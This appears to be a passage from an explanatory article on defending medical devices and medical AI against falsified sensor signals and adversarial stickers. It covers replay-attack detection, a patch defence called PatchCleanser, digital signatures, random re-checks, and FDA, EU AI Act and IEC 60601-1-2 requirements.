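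They built two simple monitors that gave an alarm when the heart stopped, slowed too much or raced. One used only the ECG, and the other required the ECG and the pulse signal to agree. When software replaced only the pulse signal with an earlier piece of recording, the second monitor lost 38% of the alarms it had raised on recordings with true emergencies. The ECG-only monitor would have kept all its alarms, because the software had not changed the ECG. When software replaced both signals with matching earlier pieces, the second monitor lost 48%.

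These were research monitors, and a commercial one may combine its sensors differently. Hospitals still have a good reason to want agreement between sensors. According to Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, up to 86% of alarms in intensive care are false, and staff who hear false alarms all day may respond slowly to a real one.

A separate detector could look for attacks rather than medical emergencies. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested six general methods that learn what normal recordings look like. They also built a seventh that checked whether the heart rate matched the pulse rate and whether a pulse followed each heartbeat after a realistic delay. With false alarms limited to about 10%, the general methods caught 89–98% of sustained attacks that pushed a signal outside its plausible range.

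Replayed recordings were much harder to catch. When both signals came from the same earlier moment, the detectors did no better than guessing. Both signals had realistic shapes, and the replayed pulse followed the replayed heartbeat, so checking one against the other did not help.

The false alarms would be a serious problem on a ward. The table shows the share of ten-second pieces that two of the methods flagged as attacks. Each method used the setting that had best balanced missed attacks and false alarms in an earlier test.

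| Method | Normal recordings | Recordings with faults or false alarms | Real emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 25% | 47% | 30% |
| TranAD | 14% | 18% | 20% |

A day contains 8,640 ten-second pieces, so even a 14% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,200 false warnings a day for one patient with a normal heartbeat. A hospital would choose a stricter setting, but would then miss more attacks. The figures for real emergencies are more worrying, because a doctor might ignore a dangerous heartbeat that the software had labelled an attack. Another model, trained on examples of attacks, recognised them very well but almost never recognised a real emergency.

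More information about the patient can make the check stricter. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* describes a detector that predicts each patient's next readings. It also describes a strong attacker who has a copy of the detector's model and sends readings close to its predictions, with a constant error added. Any such check has to tolerate some difference between prediction and measurement, and the attacker can add an error up to that limit. If a glucose check tolerates a difference of 20 mg/dL, a constant error of that size gets through. For the person in the earlier example, whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin, that means half a unit too much insulin. The check still makes the four-unit overdose in that example much harder to cause.

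Adding different kinds of sensor helps only if the software is designed to handle deliberately false readings from one of them. The 2019 survey describes an attack on motion sensors that defeated a standard method for combining readings, which engineers had designed to handle random errors, not errors chosen by an attacker. A later method used the physical relationship between two kinds of motion sensor to detect false signals. Heart rate and pulse rate have a similar relationship, but glucose has no similarly related measurement that a pump could take every few minutes. A second glucose sensor may therefore be the best available check.

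### Is there something on the lens?

Cameras need different checks, because nothing is wrong with the sensor when somebody puts a sticker on the lens. Staff could photograph a plain white card every morning. Suppose the card has a pixel value of 240, and a smudge has an opacity of 0.2 and a colour value of 20. Li and colleagues' blending formula gives

0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 20 = 196

Software could easily detect the smudge, which would be 44 steps darker than the rest of the card. Uneven light can also darken part of the card, but turning the card or moving the lamp would change that pattern and not a smudge on the lens. Fingerprints would cause alarms too, which might be useful because a dirty lens could also make the model miss a melanoma.

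The check would not catch a sticker attached afterwards or a mark on the patient's skin. For skin, a second photograph with the mole in a different part of the picture is more informative, because ink beside the mole moves with it, while a smudge on the lens stays in the same place.

Taking more photographs can also weaken a pattern that works only from certain angles. But the app must combine the answers carefully. Suppose a sticker hides a melanoma in 80% of photographs, independently each time. If the app takes three and goes with the majority, the attack succeeds in

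0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases, so the extra photographs have helped the attacker. A majority vote helps only against an attack that works less than half of the time.

If the app instead flags the mole whenever any of the three photographs looks suspicious, the attacker has to succeed all three times, which happens in about 51% of cases (0.8³). This rule also causes more false alarms. An app that wrongly flags 8% of harmless moles from one photograph would flag about 22% from three (1 − 0.92³). Both calculations treat the photographs as independent, but one sticker affects all three in similar ways, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

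Attackers who use expectation over transformation design their patterns to work from different angles, so repeat photographs would work best against crude attacks and accidents. Nobody seems to have published a test of this defence against a sticker on a medical camera.

### Training a model to resist

In the usual form of adversarial training, the developer looks for the model settings θ that solve

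minimise over θ the average of [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner part finds the most harmful small change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the model to give the right answer despite that change. The two parts repeat many times, so training takes much longer than usual.

The model learns to resist only the changes that the inner part can produce. Resisting small digital changes, as Neethunath and colleagues' skin models did, does not show that a model will resist a dot on the lens. A developer could replace δ with simulated dots, stickers or flickering light. If the simulation was accurate, the model might then resist those, but still fail when somebody wrote "benign" beside the mole.

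Certified defences offer a guarantee for a whole class of attacks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published a well-known one in 2021, called *PatchCleanser*. It assumes that the attacker controls one square patch of a known maximum size, which may be anywhere in the picture and contain any pattern. The defence then works as follows:

1. The program covers part of the picture with a blank square and asks the model for a label. It repeats this with the square in different positions, chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch.
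2. If the labels all agree, the program accepts the answer.
3. If some labels disagree with the majority, the program keeps the first square in place for each of them and adds a second square in every position.
4. If the disagreeing label stays the same whatever the second square covers, the program accepts it, because the first square has probably hidden the patch. Otherwise it accepts the majority's answer.

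For some pictures, a developer can prove that no patch of the assumed size could change the model's answer. The proof requires the model to label the unattacked picture correctly with every possible pair of squares covering parts of it. On ImageNet, a model with this defence labelled 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, about one percentage point fewer than without it. For a patch covering 2% of the picture, the guarantee held for 62.1% of pictures.

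This kind of guarantee covers every possible pattern inside the square, so it holds whether the attacker edits the file or prints the patch. That makes it more useful against physical attacks than one that covers only small changes to every pixel. But a real patch can also affect the rest of the picture. A shiny sticker might reflect light onto the skin, and a large dark one might make the phone brighten the whole photograph. The proof doesn't cover these effects or a lens sticker with 25 separate smudges.

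This defence would probably miss small melanomas. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch covering 2% is about 32 pixels wide. With six positions along each side, the blank square has to be 64 pixels wide to be sure of hiding the patch, so at least one position will also hide any mole up to 32 pixels wide. When the square covers a small melanoma, the model receives only healthy skin and will probably classify it as harmless. Adding a second square won't change that result, so the program will treat the melanoma as an attacker's patch and report the mole as harmless.

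So this defence could miss a cancer that the undefended model would have caught, even without an attack. An app that crops the picture closely around the mole would avoid this, because the mole would be much larger than the blank square. The published tests used everyday photographs, in which the main object usually fills much of the picture, so they are little help in estimating how often the problem would occur in a clinic.

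### What a signature can prove

A digital signature is a code that a device computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the device signed, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Mirsky and colleagues' altered scans would have failed this check, and encryption would have kept their hidden computer from reading the originals.

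In the notation used earlier, w′ is the world after the attacker has changed it and A is the acquisition chain. The device signs the recorded data:

signature = Sign( key, A(w′) )

A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a recording since the device signed it, but not that the recording shows the patient's true state, because the false light or voltage reaches the device before it signs the data. Encryption has the same limit. If an incubator's sensor records a false temperature, encryption keeps that reading private and intact on its way to the nurses' station, but does not correct it.

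A fraudster could use a signature to make a fake image more convincing. If an insurer accepts any photograph that a phone has signed, the fraudster can display a fabricated picture on a monitor and photograph the screen. The signature is valid because the phone did take the photograph. To catch this, the insurer would need other evidence, such as depth measurements that show a flat screen instead of an arm.

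Signatures also cause problems for honest users, because an app that crops or compresses a signed photograph changes the file, and the old signature no longer matches. The hospital must either keep the original too or trust the app to sign the new version.

Preuveneers recommends network measures for devices that nobody can update, but these have a similar limit. Hospitals can put such devices in a separate part of the network, restrict their connections and block their USB ports. This makes it harder to change data after capture or install malicious software, but it doesn't stop someone from using a pen or an antenna to alter what the device captures.

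### What a second person can check

A clinic could repeat a small random share of measurements with a different instrument, including some that looked normal. If one reading in 20 gets such a check and somebody falsifies 30 readings in the same way, the chance of checking at least one false reading is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Random checks are therefore quite good at finding repeated fraud, but they do little to protect one patient from a single attack, because 95% of single false readings would get no second measurement. A clinic can reduce this risk by always repeating a measurement before an irreversible treatment.

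People also need time to investigate warnings. Preuveneers thinks a warning system should send unusual events to a person and learn from that person's decisions, but he warns that a detector nobody trusts is worse than having no detector. With over a thousand false warnings per patient a day, staff would have no reason to trust the detector.

### American rules

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could make them vulnerable to cyber threats. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must also provide updates, list the software's components and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

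The section does not mention false signals at a sensor or altered objects in front of a camera. Its requirement for reasonable assurance is broad enough that the FDA could ask about them, at least for a connected device. A device that cannot connect could fall outside the section even if its wiring picks up radio waves. Software updates are also of limited use against these attacks, because they cannot add a shield or a missing filter.

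The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in June 2025, explains what a manufacturer should submit. It recommends a threat model, a systematic account of who might attack the device and how. Manufacturers should assume, for example, that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The guidance also recommends testing the device with malformed or unexpected inputs and having testers try to break into it.

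A careful manufacturer could add an attacker with a lens sticker or a radio transmitter to the same threat model. The guidance does not prescribe a test for either attack, and its examples mostly concern software, networks and stored data.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its list of threats includes inputs deliberately made or changed to cause a wrong classification. That description fits a sticker beside a mole as well as an edited file. But the draft does not set a physical test for this threat or a level of performance that a model must reach under attack. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, makes recommendations and is not binding on manufacturers as section 524B is.

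### European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. The article lists adversarial examples among these inputs and does not limit them to edited files.

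Under the EU AI Act, a medical AI system generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Article 15 of the Act does not describe a test or set a maximum error rate under attack. It is also unclear how far the term "unauthorised third parties" covers the attackers most likely to succeed with a medical device. The term plainly covers a stranger who puts a sticker on a clinic's camera, but it may not cover a dishonest dermatologist who is allowed to use the camera, or a patient who draws on their own arm.

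These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices, and December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems. Systems on sale before their date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

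Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation still applies. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, protect devices against unauthorised access and make them immune enough to electromagnetic interference to work as intended. A manufacturer who knows that a radio signal can falsify an incubator's temperature reading would find it hard to justify leaving that out of a risk assessment. Like Article 15, though, the regulation does not specify a test in which someone tries to deceive the sensor.

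### The interference test

The international standard IEC 60601-1-2 requires physical tests in which a laboratory exposes electrical medical equipment to radio waves, static discharges, magnetic fields and disturbances in its power supply. The equipment must remain safe and keep performing the functions whose failure would create an unacceptable risk. The test levels depend on where people will use the equipment, since a home may contain different sources of interference from a hospital.

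The shielding and filters that help a device pass the test also make some attacks harder, because they work whatever the source of the interference. But the test signals represent disturbances that a device is likely to encounter. The laboratory doesn't search for the signal that raises a particular incubator's temperature reading, or shape the interference like a heartbeat, as an attacker might. The 2019 survey repeats two researchers' warning that laboratories test equipment only against "unintentional parasitic signals".

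The incubator that Tu and colleagues deceived had presumably passed an interference test before a hospital could use it. The researchers still changed its temperature reading from the next room, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a device can resist a deliberate attack.

The standard also covers only some physical attacks. It does not include tests for whether infrared light can stop a pump from detecting drops, whether music can shift a pressure sensor's readings, or whether a sticker can make a model miss a melanoma. Pacemakers and other implants have separate standards.

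None of these American, European or international texts expressly requires a manufacturer to test a device against deliberate physical deception, but several leave room for a regulator to ask for such tests. The regulator would then need a test that different laboratories could repeat, but *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* found no common method for measuring how susceptible a device is to false signals. Researchers often did not report basic details of their equipment, and some attacks worked only in such narrow ranges that a laboratory testing in larger steps could miss them.
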